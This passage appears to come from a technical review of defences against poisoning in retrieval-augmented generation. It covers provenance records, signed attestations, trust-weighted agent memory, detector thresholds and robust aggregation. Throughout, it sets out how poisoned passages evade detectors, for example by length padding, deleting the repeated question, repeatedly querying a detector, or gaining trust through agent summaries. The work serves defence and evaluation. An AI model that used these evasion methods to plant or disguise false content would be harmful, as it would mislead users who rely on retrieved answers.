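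A lookup takes about 79 microseconds and uses no language model. In a collection of 4.4 million passages, RAGTRAP found and deleted 100 passages from one source in 43 microseconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a full scan. These times exclude updating a real database. Even the scan is fast enough for an investigation, so the speed matters less than having the records. The records take up about 575 megabytes per million passages.

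The researchers also measured how much clean text an operator would lose. They mixed planted passages into 206 documents, three in each. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were clean. Revoking the attacker's source removed only the 618 planted passages.

Kapelinski and Kreutz got that perfect result because of how they set up the test. The data had no real records of origin, so they assigned every poisoned passage to one attacker and the clean passages to other sources. Real sources often contain both clean and poisoned passages. A hacked local newspaper may have published thousands of accurate articles before the attack, and revoking it would delete them all. How finely the operator defines a source also matters. If the source is the whole website, the operator must either leave a malicious Wikipedia edit in place or remove all Wikipedia content from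 the database. Recording the individual editor would help where the site provides that information.

The lookup also fails if the investigator's copy differs from the stored passage by even one character. It found the source of 99% of the poisoned passages when none were altered, 69% when the researchers altered about 30% of them, and 50% when they altered about half. An operator can avoid this by logging which stored passages the system used for each answer and looking those up directly.

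The missing 1% were five passages whose exact text also came from a clean source. RAGTRAP does not assign a source in such cases, so an attacker might avoid attribution by getting identical text into the collection through two websites.

Kapelinski and Kreutz say that RAGTRAP doesn't detect poison. The signature on D4's record would prove which website supplied the claim about 1957, but it would be valid whether the bridge opened in 1957 or 1931.

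### RAGShield and the insider problem

Records of origin can also keep documents out. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a preprint about government services, proposes that every document carry an attestation,

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩,

where h is the document's hash, s its source, τ a trust level, k the signing key, t the time and σ the signature. Federal regulations get a trust level of 1.0, agency publications 0.8, public comments 0.3 and unsigned material 0.1. The system blocks documents with forged signatures and those in which more than 20% of the text is hidden from readers. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that a later version of the preprint addresses a different problem, which may be why *TriShieldRAG* describes RAGShield as a registry of numbers. The results below belong to the first version.

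Patil offers a proof that if a share p of the documents has valid attestations, outsiders' attack success rate can't exceed (1 − p) times the rate without a defence. When the system admits only signed documents, p is 1 and outsiders can't plant anything, provided they can't forge a signature. The bound is less convincing for a mixed collection. PoisonedRAG needs only five texts among millions, so an attacker who could still add unsigned documents might succeed even if unsigned documents made up a tiny share of the collection.

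Because an insider's document has a valid signature, RAGShield compares every new document's embedding with those already in the collection and makes three further checks.

| Check | What raises a flag | A genuine correction that could also raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Similarity to an authoritative document between 0.55 and 0.92 | An amendment to an existing rule |
| Corroboration | Too few existing documents with a similarity of at least 0.75 | The first notice of a new policy |
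| Size of the claim | Similarity below 0.70 to the average document on the topic | A rule that changes the subject substantially |

The contradiction check flags documents on the same subject that aren't near-copies, whether or not they contradict each other. Most honest additions to a collection fit that description. A document with only one figure changed might score above 0.92 and pass, although Patil reports catching a change from $15,000 to $15,500.

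Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. Signatures alone stopped every attack from outside but had no effect on attacks by insiders. Those succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% if the insiders also knew the defence and planted fake corroborating documents. With the extra checks, no attack succeeded.

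The result is weaker than it looks because the attacks were much less effective than PoisonedRAG's, which succeeded 97% of the time, and the system simulated its public-key signatures with a simpler method. The content checks also stopped every attack without the signatures, so the test gives no evidence that combining the two prevents more attacks. Patil reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is little evidence of how the system treats genuine amendments, because the content checks skip documents already in the collection and the only additions described are attacks.

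Insiders who edited an approved document in place still succeeded 17.5% of the time, because RAGShield examines documents only when they arrive. Patil proposes recording each document's hash and checking it later, which would expose the edit unless the insider could also sign a new record. The content checks also assume that the existing collection is clean. The attack success rate rose to 5.7% when 5% of the collection was already poisoned, and to about 13% when 20% was.

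### Ranking by trust, and the agent-memory study

RAGShield also uses trust to rank documents. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by τ^α, where α controls how much trust counts. With α = 1, a public comment that matches the question perfectly scores 0.30, and a federal regulation with a similarity of only 0.31 ranks above it. An operator might want this for tax rules. But if the council's official page still gave the wrong year for the Arden Bridge, local websites with the correct year would have little chance of reaching the model.

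Karunanidhi (2026) measured this drawback in the preprint *Utility Under Attack*, which is about the memory of AI agents. These agents store text from past conversations, web pages and tools and retrieve it in later sessions, so their memory works much like a RAG collection. Karunanidhi's company develops the memory system in the study, which makes the unfavourable results easier to believe.

The poisoned memories were ordinary false statements, such as that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the real number is 20. A language model wrote them in one pass, three for each of 120 questions, and they made up 1.2% of the stored text. Before saving anything, the system ran a four-stage content screen. The screen had caught 83% of planted instructions in separate tests, but it rejected none of the 360 poisoned memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen wouldn't help, because recognising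 the false number requires knowing the true one. A screen with access to an independent record could do better, but for a private fact such as a user's playlist count, the memory may be the only record.

The system's other defence adds a bonus for trusted channels to each memory's similarity score. Trust depends on how the text arrived: the user's own messages count as trusted, and web pages and tool output don't. If w_s and w_p are the weights on similarity and trust, a trusted memory outranks an untrusted one when

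s_untrusted − s_trusted < (w_p / w_s) × (τ_trusted − τ_untrusted).

With the weights the company had shipped, a trusted memory could win with a similarity up to 0.175 lower. The poisoned memories had gained about 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so the bonus for trusted memories was too small to offset the gain. Karunanidhi raised the weight until the penalty on untrusted text was 0.245, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45. A trusted memory could then win with a similarity up to 0.54 lower.

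| Stored text | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | None needed | 85.0% |
| Poisoned | None | 30.0% |
| Poisoned | Shipped trust weight | No detectable improvement (p = 0.80) |
| Poisoned, with mostly harmless text among the untrusted memories | None | 31.7% |
| The same | Higher trust weight | 70.0% |
| Poisoned, with the true evidence also untrusted | Higher trust weight | 4.2% |

The higher weight also restored accuracy on the original poisoned memories by excluding almost all untrusted text. This did little harm as long as the answers came from trusted channels, but when the true evidence came through an untrusted channel, none of it reached the model for any of the 120 questions.

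Karunanidhi concludes that this way of adding trust to similarity has no usable setting, at least for the similarities measured. A bonus large enough to overcome the attacker's 0.32 also puts irrelevant trusted text above relevant untrusted text. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places each kind of source can take in the retrieved set instead of lowering its scores, but doesn't test the idea.

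All of these rankings also depend on correct trust labels. Karunanidhi assumes that attackers can't raise the trust level of their own text, but cites work by Louck showing how they might. An agent may summarise an untrusted web page and store the summary as its own, or a trusted tool may repeat the false statement. Planted content also got past the origin filter through summaries in the LightRAG thesis. A record of origin therefore has to follow the text through every summary and copy, with the trust level of the least trusted source used.

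## Setting a threshold and testing a detector

Karunanidhi found no setting for the trust bonus that kept out the poisoned documents and still let in the true evidence. Any detector that scores documents can have the same problem, because someone has to choose the score at which a document counts as poisoned. Even if a detector ranks documents well, there may be no usable threshold, or someone may have set the wrong one.

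### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one document in 1,000 is poisoned. In a collection of 100,000 documents, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean documents. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged documents, or 1.8%, are poisoned.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

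πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of documents that are poisoned, D is the share of those that the detector catches, and F is the false-positive rate. When π is small, F matters far more than D. Catching all 100 poisoned documents would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

A 5% false-positive rate also affects ordinary users. If the retriever fetches ten clean documents for a question and errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Errors probably aren't independent, since documents about one subject tend to share a style. Correlated errors would affect fewer questions but remove more documents from each.

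| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right | Clean questions that lose at least one of ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 40% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 1.0% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of the poison at every false-positive rate, which is optimistic.

The share of poison also depends on where the operator runs the detector, because retrieval concentrates poison. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each test question, which was 0.10% of one scientific collection and 0.14% of another. With a retriever that matched on both keywords and meaning, the top ten results contained on average 5.0 planted documents in the first collection and 4.2 in the second.

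If half of the ten retrieved documents are poisoned, about 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. But an operator doesn't know which questions are under attack. If only one question in 1,000 is, the detector also has to check the documents for the other 999, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A test that uses only attacked questions therefore makes a detector look much more precise than it would be in use.

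### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75% of poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of 5%, 50% at a rate of 1%, and only 22% at 0.1%.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. Suppose clean documents score below 0.05, the poisoned documents used in development score about 0.90, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.50. A new attack then produces documents that score 0.20. They still rank above every clean document, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the detector misses all of them.

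Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would fix this, but the operator must know to lower it. Operators can measure the false-positive rate with clean documents alone, and most have plenty of those. But measuring the miss rate requires poisoned documents like the attacker's, which the operator may never have seen.

### The cost rule

If a detector's score is a genuine probability, the operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. If r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block, blocking is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

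p × r ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

When the two errors are equally harmful, the operator should block at 50%. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 9%, and at 100 times it falls to about 1%. A wrong opening year for the Arden Bridge might justify a ratio near 1, while a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet would justify a much higher one.

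In the first example, a flagged document has only a 1.8% chance of being poisoned. Blocking every flagged document is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 55.5 times as much harm as a false block. A hospital might accept that ratio for documents about doses, but few operators would accept it for documents about opening dates.

The operator can also send a document to a person for review. Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false block, and a review costs a tenth as much as a false block. The cheapest policy is then to let through documents with less than a 1% chance of being poisoned, block those with more than a 90% chance, and review the rest. With the detector in the first example, a person would have to read all 5,085 flagged documents to find the 90 poisoned ones.

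The rule fails if the score isn't the actual probability that a document is poisoned. Suppose half of the development documents were poisoned, and 90% of those that scored 0.90 were poisoned, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where one document in 1,000 is poisoned, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. An operator with a cost ratio of 10 would block the document at its original score but should let it through at the corrected one.

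This correction assumes that poisoned and clean documents each get the same range of scores as they did in development. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried correcting their detector's scores for the share of poisoned documents. Total cost didn't change for medical or financial documents, but it rose from 200 to 325 per 1,000 questions for legal ones.

### What detectors can learn from a test set

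Kumar and Sahaym argue that many published detection results depend more on how researchers wrote the poison than on how well the detector works. Their paper is a preprint. After a conference rejected an earlier version, they withdrew all of its results and rebuilt the experiments.

A survey of 21 published evaluations of defences confirmed that the poisoned documents in eight of them contained the target question word for word. In five others, the poisoned documents had a different telltale feature, such as unusual length or repeated text. Two had neither, and there was too little published material on the remaining six to tell. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

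The repeated question comes from PoisonedRAG, whose code puts it at the start of each planted text. The published archive of planted texts omits the question, so two groups can both report testing against PoisonedRAG but use different documents. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the TrustRAG paper describes its standard test as leaving out the question, but the released code includes it.

D-SCAN, one of the five with another telltale feature, was tested on planted texts of 119 to 162 words and clean passages that were all 100 words long. A program that only counts words would reach an AUROC of 0.999 on this data, so the difference in length could explain D-SCAN's results.

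Kumar and Sahaym propose two measures that anyone can compute from a test set before running a detector:

- **Containment** is the share of poisoned documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
- **Length overlap** is the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean documents.

If containment is 1, a detector could find the poison just by looking for the question, and if length overlap is 0, it could find most of the poison by counting words. In either case, a near-perfect result is no evidence that the detector can do more than that.

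One study tested ten defences on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, retrieving ten documents per question. The main attack planted five poisoned documents for each question.

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Counting words caught every poisoned document in the medical collection with no false positives. The result on the legal collection means less, because the researchers cut every clean contract passage to exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length is easy to spot. Containment is the same in all four collections, so it can't explain why detectors did better on some than on others.

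### Deleting the repeated question

The clearest test uses Natural Questions, the only collection for which Kumar and Sahaym used poison written by the PoisonedRAG researchers. They ran each detector on the poisoned texts as the attack inserts them, then again after deleting only the question from the start of each text. The retriever still fetched 93% of the shortened texts, down from 99%, so they remained a threat.

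RAGuard lost the most among the published filters. It measures how well a language model predicts different parts of a document and how similar the document is to the question. It flags a document if any of three tests gives a score as extreme as those of the most extreme 2.5% of clean documents. One test has a cutoff at each end, so the four cutoffs together can wrongly flag up to 10% of clean documents.

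With the question in place, RAGuard had an AUROC of 0.953 and missed 19.1% of the poisoned documents. Without it, the AUROC fell to 0.758 and the miss rate rose to 76.3%.

| Detector | With the question: missed / wrongly flagged | Question deleted: missed / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
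| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 1.5% / 1.0% | 11.8% / 1.4% |
| Looking only for the question | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

Before the question was deleted, simply searching for it did better than RAGuard on both kinds of error. Changing RAGuard's threshold wouldn't have helped much after the deletion, because RAGuard had lost most of its ability to tell the documents apart. When Kumar and Sahaym set the false-positive rate to exactly 5%, RAGuard missed 21.6% of the poison before the deletion and 79.6% after it.

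The perplexity filter missed every poisoned document in both versions, which fits the earlier evidence that perplexity is a poor test for fluent poison. The same filter missed only 6.2% on the medical collection, but there Kumar and Sahaym had generated the poison themselves from a template instead of using the original researchers' prose.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Kumar and Sahaym also built a detector, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a document is poisoned. Its inputs include the document's length, whether it repeats the question, its embedding, and how it compares with the other retrieved documents. The detector made no errors on the original medical poison.

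They then padded the poisoned documents to the length of clean ones. The filler was sentences from clean documents with their words shuffled, which added length but no readable content. The scorer's AUROC was still 0.953 (the match with RAGuard's figure is a coincidence), but at the threshold in use it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. The share of poisoned documents that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

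The scorer had learned to associate short length with poisoning, so padding a poisoned document lowered its score. Most padded documents still scored higher than most clean ones, but nearly all fell below the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents, the scorer would have missed 32.1% of the padded ones.

An operator who looked only at the AUROC wouldn't have noticed this failure. A model built from decision trees, given the same inputs, missed none of the padded documents. Removing the length input from the neural network cut its miss rate to 2.6%. The example shows that a detector can rank documents well and still have a useless threshold, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

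The choice of filler matters for some of the other detectors.

| Detector | Missed: original medical poison | Missed: padded with shuffled words | Missed: padded with ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0% | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 15.1% | 40.5% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 0% | 51.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 6.2% | 0% | 36.1% |

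RAGuard and the perplexity filter easily detect padding made of shuffled words, because a language model can't predict it. Padding made of ordinary sentences makes the whole document look normal. Kumar and Sahaym concluded from the shuffled-word results that length doesn't cause the perplexity filter to fail on padded documents. A real attacker would have no reason to use shuffled words, so the last column is a better guide to the practical risk.

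Some test sets are also too easy to be useful for comparing thresholds. On the original medical poison, no document scored between 0.5 and the threshold from the cost rule, so both thresholds produced the same decisions. The same happened in 12 of the 26 combinations of collection and poison, although in some of these the two errors had equal costs, so the thresholds were identical.

The cost rule did make a difference where scores were less extreme. On padded legal poison, it lowered the scorer's miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. This reduced the total cost by 38% at the costs the researchers assumed.

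### The released code did much better

Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of most of the defences, but they also ran the released code for RAGDefender and TrustRAG's clustering stage on PoisonedRAG's original texts. Both look for groups of similar documents, so deleting the question should affect them less. In a set of five clean and five poisoned documents, deleting it reduced the share of poisoned documents that TrustRAG removed only from 99.6% to 98.0%. RAGDefender's share fell from 88.4% to 83.0%.

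The losses were larger when the two filters received only the top five documents from the retriever. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the retrieved poison with the question and 85.0% without it, while RAGDefender removed 71.4% and 59.6%. Deleting the question also cut the average number of poisoned documents in the top five from 4.79 to 2.40, so RAGDefender let fewer through per question (0.97 instead of 1.37) even though it removed a smaller share.

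These results weaken the claim that detectors depend on the repeated question. RAGuard does, but TrustRAG and RAGDefender rely mostly on the similarity of the five planted texts, which also comes from how PoisonedRAG builds its poison.

TrustRAG's 99.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because a filter that deleted every document it received would have scored 100%. With the question in place, all of the top five documents were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed every document for 84 questions.

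### Limits of the evidence

The experiments are small. Each collection had 100 target questions, but only 40 were for the final test. All the main results come from one retriever without a reranker, and the collections are about a hundredth the size of those in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. The detectors' thresholds also came from small samples. A 99th percentile based on 200 documents depends on just the few highest scores.

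RAGuard's fall was measured on Kumar and Sahaym's own implementation, because they had no released code to run. Their first implementation of another detector, DRS, contained an error that made it block most clean documents, which they corrected before publishing these results. Their RAGuard implementation could contain a similar error, although its false-positive rate was close to the one the method's design implies.

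The two measures also predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence that Kumar and Sahaym checked. They claim only that the measures predict which collections are too easy, and they base that claim on just four collections. High containment or low length overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust a near-perfect result, but it can't show how a particular detector would do on better poison.

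An attacker who can query a detector can do more than remove these two features. Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker query their scorer up to 500 times per document, and the scorer missed 97.7% of the resulting documents that the retriever fetched. The same documents raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16.2% to 89.7%, although the attacker had never queried RAGuard. TrustRAG missed only 6.9% of them, but it also removed 48.7% of the clean documents.

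### Evidence from two other studies

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks and 7 defences and evaluates them by the final answers. Two of the defences are simple detectors, one using perplexity and the other flagging documents whose embeddings are unusually long vectors. On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time with no defence, 60% with the perplexity filter and 61% with the vector-length filter. For the CorruptRAG attack, the figures were 89%, 90% and 90%.

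These failures are consistent with the perplexity filter missing all of PoisonedRAG's texts in the later study. They also show that an obvious shortcut in a test set doesn't help every detector. The poisoned documents in this benchmark contain the target question, but neither filter looks for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of choosing a threshold for a large collection, whose documents come from many sources and have widely varying scores.

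TrustRAG did far better, reducing the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate to 5%. The drawback is clearest in the expanded version of the dataset, which has 30 extra correct texts for each question.

| Natural Questions with 30 extra correct texts per question | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | Not applicable | 98% |
| PoisonedRAG, no defence | 3% | 89% |
| PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG | 3% | 73% |

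In this test, the defence did more damage than the attack. Zhang and colleagues found in their logs that TrustRAG's clustering stage often removed all five retrieved texts, even when all were clean. The way they built the dataset may have contributed, because a language model wrote the extra texts for each question and the researchers put the question at the start of every one. The correct texts therefore probably resembled one another as much as planted ones do, and a search for the repeated question would have flagged them too. Real collections also contain groups of near-copies, so the same problem could occur there.

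Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects documents containing too many of the question's words, and they varied its threshold. For each document, the rule calculates the share of those words that appear in the text, giving rarer words more weight, and rejects the document if the share is at or above the threshold. The study covers only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the planted documents would have changed an answer.

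The collections were SciFact, whose questions are scientific claims, and NFCorpus, which covers health. Some planted documents contained the whole question, and others contained only four words chosen at random from it. The table shows how often at least one planted document reached the top ten, and how well the retriever ranked relevant documents without poison (nDCG, where higher is better).

| Threshold | Four-word poison reaches the top ten: SciFact | NFCorpus | Clean ranking quality: SciFact | NFCorpus |
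|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 90.1% | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| 0.95 | 78.0% | 22.3% | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.082 | 0.065 |

At 0.95, the rule also blocked every document that contained the whole question. This did little harm on SciFact but halved the quality of the ranking on NFCorpus, probably because NFCorpus questions average only about 2.5 usable words, so a relevant document often contains all of them. For the Arden Bridge, the rule would probably reject D1 and D2 along with the poison, since a page that gives the opening year is likely to contain "Arden", "Bridge" and "opened".

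Sung and colleagues conclude that no threshold works well on both collections. Their rule is much cruder than most detectors and their planted documents were not disguised, so the exact figures won't carry over to other systems. But an operator who copied the 0.95 threshold from SciFact to NFCorpus would have lost half the ranking quality, and only a test on clean NFCorpus questions would have shown the loss.

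### A short test protocol

An operator can do most of the steps below with an existing collection and a few dozen planted test documents per attack. Several of the steps adapt the reporting rules that Kumar and Sahaym propose.

1. **Set the threshold on clean documents.** Take them from the collection the detector will protect, and include near-copies and genuine corrections. Choose the threshold with one half and measure the false-positive rate on the other. Even if the detector flags none of 300 clean documents, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
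2. **Check the test poison for shortcuts.** Compute containment and length overlap for the texts exactly as they enter the collection. Then see how well a word count and a search for the question do on their own, since a useful detector has to beat both.
3. **Remove the shortcuts and test again.** Delete the repeated question, match the lengths and then do both, without moving the threshold. One such change isn't enough, because the feature that matters differs between collections. TrustRAG's and TriShieldRAG's developers each removed only the repeated question and reached opposite conclusions.
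4. **Confirm that the edited poison is still dangerous.** The retriever must still fetch it and the false claim must still be there. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both shortcuts from the medical poison, the retriever fetched only 18% of it, so a miss rate of 100% on those documents overstated the threat.
5. **Vary the attack.** Plant one document for some questions and five for others, and include a false correction like the one in D4. Someone who knows how the detector works should also try to get past it.
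6. **Report both error rates at the threshold in use.** Give the AUROC beside them. To compare two detectors, set them to the same false-positive rate.
7. **Convert the results to realistic conditions.** Estimate how many flags would be right if one document in 1,000 or 10,000 were poisoned, and how many clean questions would lose a document. Then apply the cost rule and measure how often the system still answers clean questions correctly.

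Genuine corrections are the hardest part of this test to find, and the published studies are little help. Kumar and Sahaym planned an experiment with legitimate updates but dropped it for lack of computing time, so they did not measure how often any of the ten defences would block a true correction, such as one to the Arden Bridge's opening year.

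## Removing, down-weighting or outvoting suspected documents

An operator who suspects a document can delete it, replace it, give it less weight, decline to answer or send the case to a person. The choice depends mainly on what happens if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose a detector flags D4 and D5, the two documents that give 1957 for the Arden Bridge.

| Action | If 1957 is a genuine correction | If D4 and D5 are poisoned |
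|---|---|---|
| Delete them | The system answers 1931, and users see no sign of a dispute | The system answers 1931, correctly |
| Replace them with the next-ranked documents | The correction is lost in the same way | This works unless the replacements are planted too |
| Give them less weight | The correction can still affect the answer | So can the false date |
| Decline to answer | Users get nothing, although the collection has the right date | The same |
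| Ask a person | Users wait while someone finds the council minutes | The same |

Deleting a document from the whole collection does the most damage, because every later question loses it. Leaving it out of one answer affects only that question, and the operator can reverse the decision if someone later confirms the correction. CEG-RAG replaces flagged passages one question at a time. Milder actions do less harm to clean documents, so an operator can usually justify them on weaker evidence than the cost rule requires for blocking.

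### Weighting documents by credibility

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, a peer-reviewed paper from the AAAI conference, keep suspected documents but make the model pay less attention to them. CrAM needs a credibility score sᵢ for each document from some other source, such as a language model acting as judge. It rescales the scores of the retrieved set S to run from 0 to 1:

wᵢ = (sᵢ − min S) / (max S − min S).

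A language model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. In selected heads, CrAM multiplies the attention on every word of document i by wᵢ, then rescales the attention weights so that they sum to 1. CrAM does not down-weight the question.

To select the heads, Deng and colleagues used 100 questions, each paired with a known false document. They cut that document's weight to zero in one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM uses the heads with the largest average drop. Applying the weights to all 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

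The main test gave each model four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style text, with credibility scores from GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions items each model answered correctly.

| Model | No defence | Scores shown in the prompt | Low-scoring documents deleted | CrAM | No false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
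| Llama 2 13B | 11.9 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |

CrAM did better than deletion with all three models, both here and on a second dataset, but only by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from using the scores at all, whether through deletion or CrAM.

With perfect credibility scores, Llama 3 reached 36.9% accuracy, higher than with no false document. Deng and colleagues think this happened because some of the false texts name the right answer while denying it, and the model picked it up. This may also explain part of CrAM's advantage over deletion, since deleting a false text also deletes any right answer inside it. Poisoned documents that never mention the right answer would not help the model in this way.

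The rescaling also makes CrAM harsh on documents that score only slightly lower than the others. If the judge gives D3 a score of 9, D1 and D2 a score of 8, and D4 and D5 a score of 7, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Scores of 9, 5, 5, 1 and 1 would produce the same weights. The least credible document therefore always loses all its weight in the selected heads, even in a clean set where the judge gave it a high score. Unlike deletion, this leaves the document available to the other heads. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so the operator needs a separate rule for that case.

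### Answering from each document separately

A system can also limit the effect of poison without deciding which documents contain it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, first posted in May 2024) describes one such method, RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can change only the answer drawn from it, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

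Suppose the retriever fetches ten documents. Four contain the right answer, three are poisoned and agree on a false one, and three are irrelevant to the question. A vote gives the right answer by 4 to 3. The poisoned documents make up 30% of the set but 43% of the votes, because the irrelevant documents don't count. If a fourth poisoned document replaces an irrelevant one, the vote is tied at 4 to 4, although six of the ten documents are still clean. If it replaces a correct one, the false answer wins by 4 to 3.

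Xiang and colleagues prove when an attacker can't change such a vote. Let k′ be the largest number of documents the attacker can plant, and count only the votes of the clean documents that remain. The result is safe if

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > k′.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. In the example, the clean documents give four votes to the right answer and none to any other. The margin of 4 protects against three planted documents but not four, because it must exceed the number planted. If a single honest page repeated the false answer, the margin would fall to 3 and the guarantee would no longer cover three planted documents.

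Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest" don't match word for word, so RobustRAG has two other ways to combine them. The keyword version keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them without seeing any passage. The decoding version adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. If the leading word isn't far enough ahead, this version can use the word the model would have written without any documents. The researchers test both versions by going through the responses an attacker could cause and scoring the worst one.

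They certified RobustRAG on 100 questions per dataset, with ten passages and one of them planted.

| Dataset | Correct with no attack | Guaranteed correct under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

On Natural Questions, the guarantee covered 43% to 68% of the questions the system answered correctly without an attack, depending on the model and version. Real attacks did less damage than this worst case allows. PoisonedRAG's success rate on the two short-answer datasets fell from a range of 37–80% to 3–15%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, rather than ten times, because each run of the model processes only one short passage.

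The certificate can be computed only for test questions, because it requires the clean documents and the right answer, and an operator has neither for a live question.

The keyword version can also keep an answer that most documents don't support. At the settings for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. In the example, seven documents give an answer, so the threshold is 1.4 and both the right and the false answer are kept. The model then receives them in alphabetical order without their counts and has to choose. If five or fewer documents give an answer, even the answer from a single planted document is kept. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds improve the guarantee but remove more correct keywords, which would hurt most when only a few documents contain the answer.

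### Declining to answer when the vote is close

An operator can apply similar arithmetic to the votes actually cast, including any from poisoned documents. If at most k′ votes come from poisoned documents and the leading answer is ahead by more than k′, it would still lead after losing k′ votes, so the honest documents favour it too. The system could answer in those cases and otherwise decline. At 4 to 3, it would decline even if the operator expected only one poisoned document, because the lead is only one vote.

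An operator can apply this rule without knowing any correct answers in advance, but every question whose answer appears in k′ documents or fewer goes unanswered. For the Arden Bridge, D1 and D2 give a margin of 2 when nothing is poisoned, so a system set to guard against two planted documents would never give the date. Cordon-MAS, which is similarly cautious, declined to answer 40% of clean questions.

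The system can instead report the disagreement, for example that two pages give 1931 and two more recent ones give 1957, with links to all four. If the newer date is a genuine correction, this keeps it in the answer and lets the reader check it. Reporting the disagreement doesn't help when another program needs a single value, or when the reader can't check something like a drug dose.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

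*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, posted September 2025) also starts with separate answers but uses them to choose documents. The method has four steps.

1. Answer the question from each document separately, and drop the documents that produce "I don't know".
2. Test every pair of answers with an NLI model, and link two documents if their answers contradict each other.
3. Find the largest group of documents with no links between them. If several groups are equally large, prefer the one with higher-ranked documents.
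4. Give that group to the model, which writes the final answer from the full text.

In the example of ten documents, the first step removes the three that don't answer the question. Each of the four correct documents contradicts each of the three poisoned ones, which makes 12 links, and the largest group with no links between its members is the four correct documents. With a fourth poisoned document, two groups of four tie, and the method chooses the one containing the highest-ranked document.

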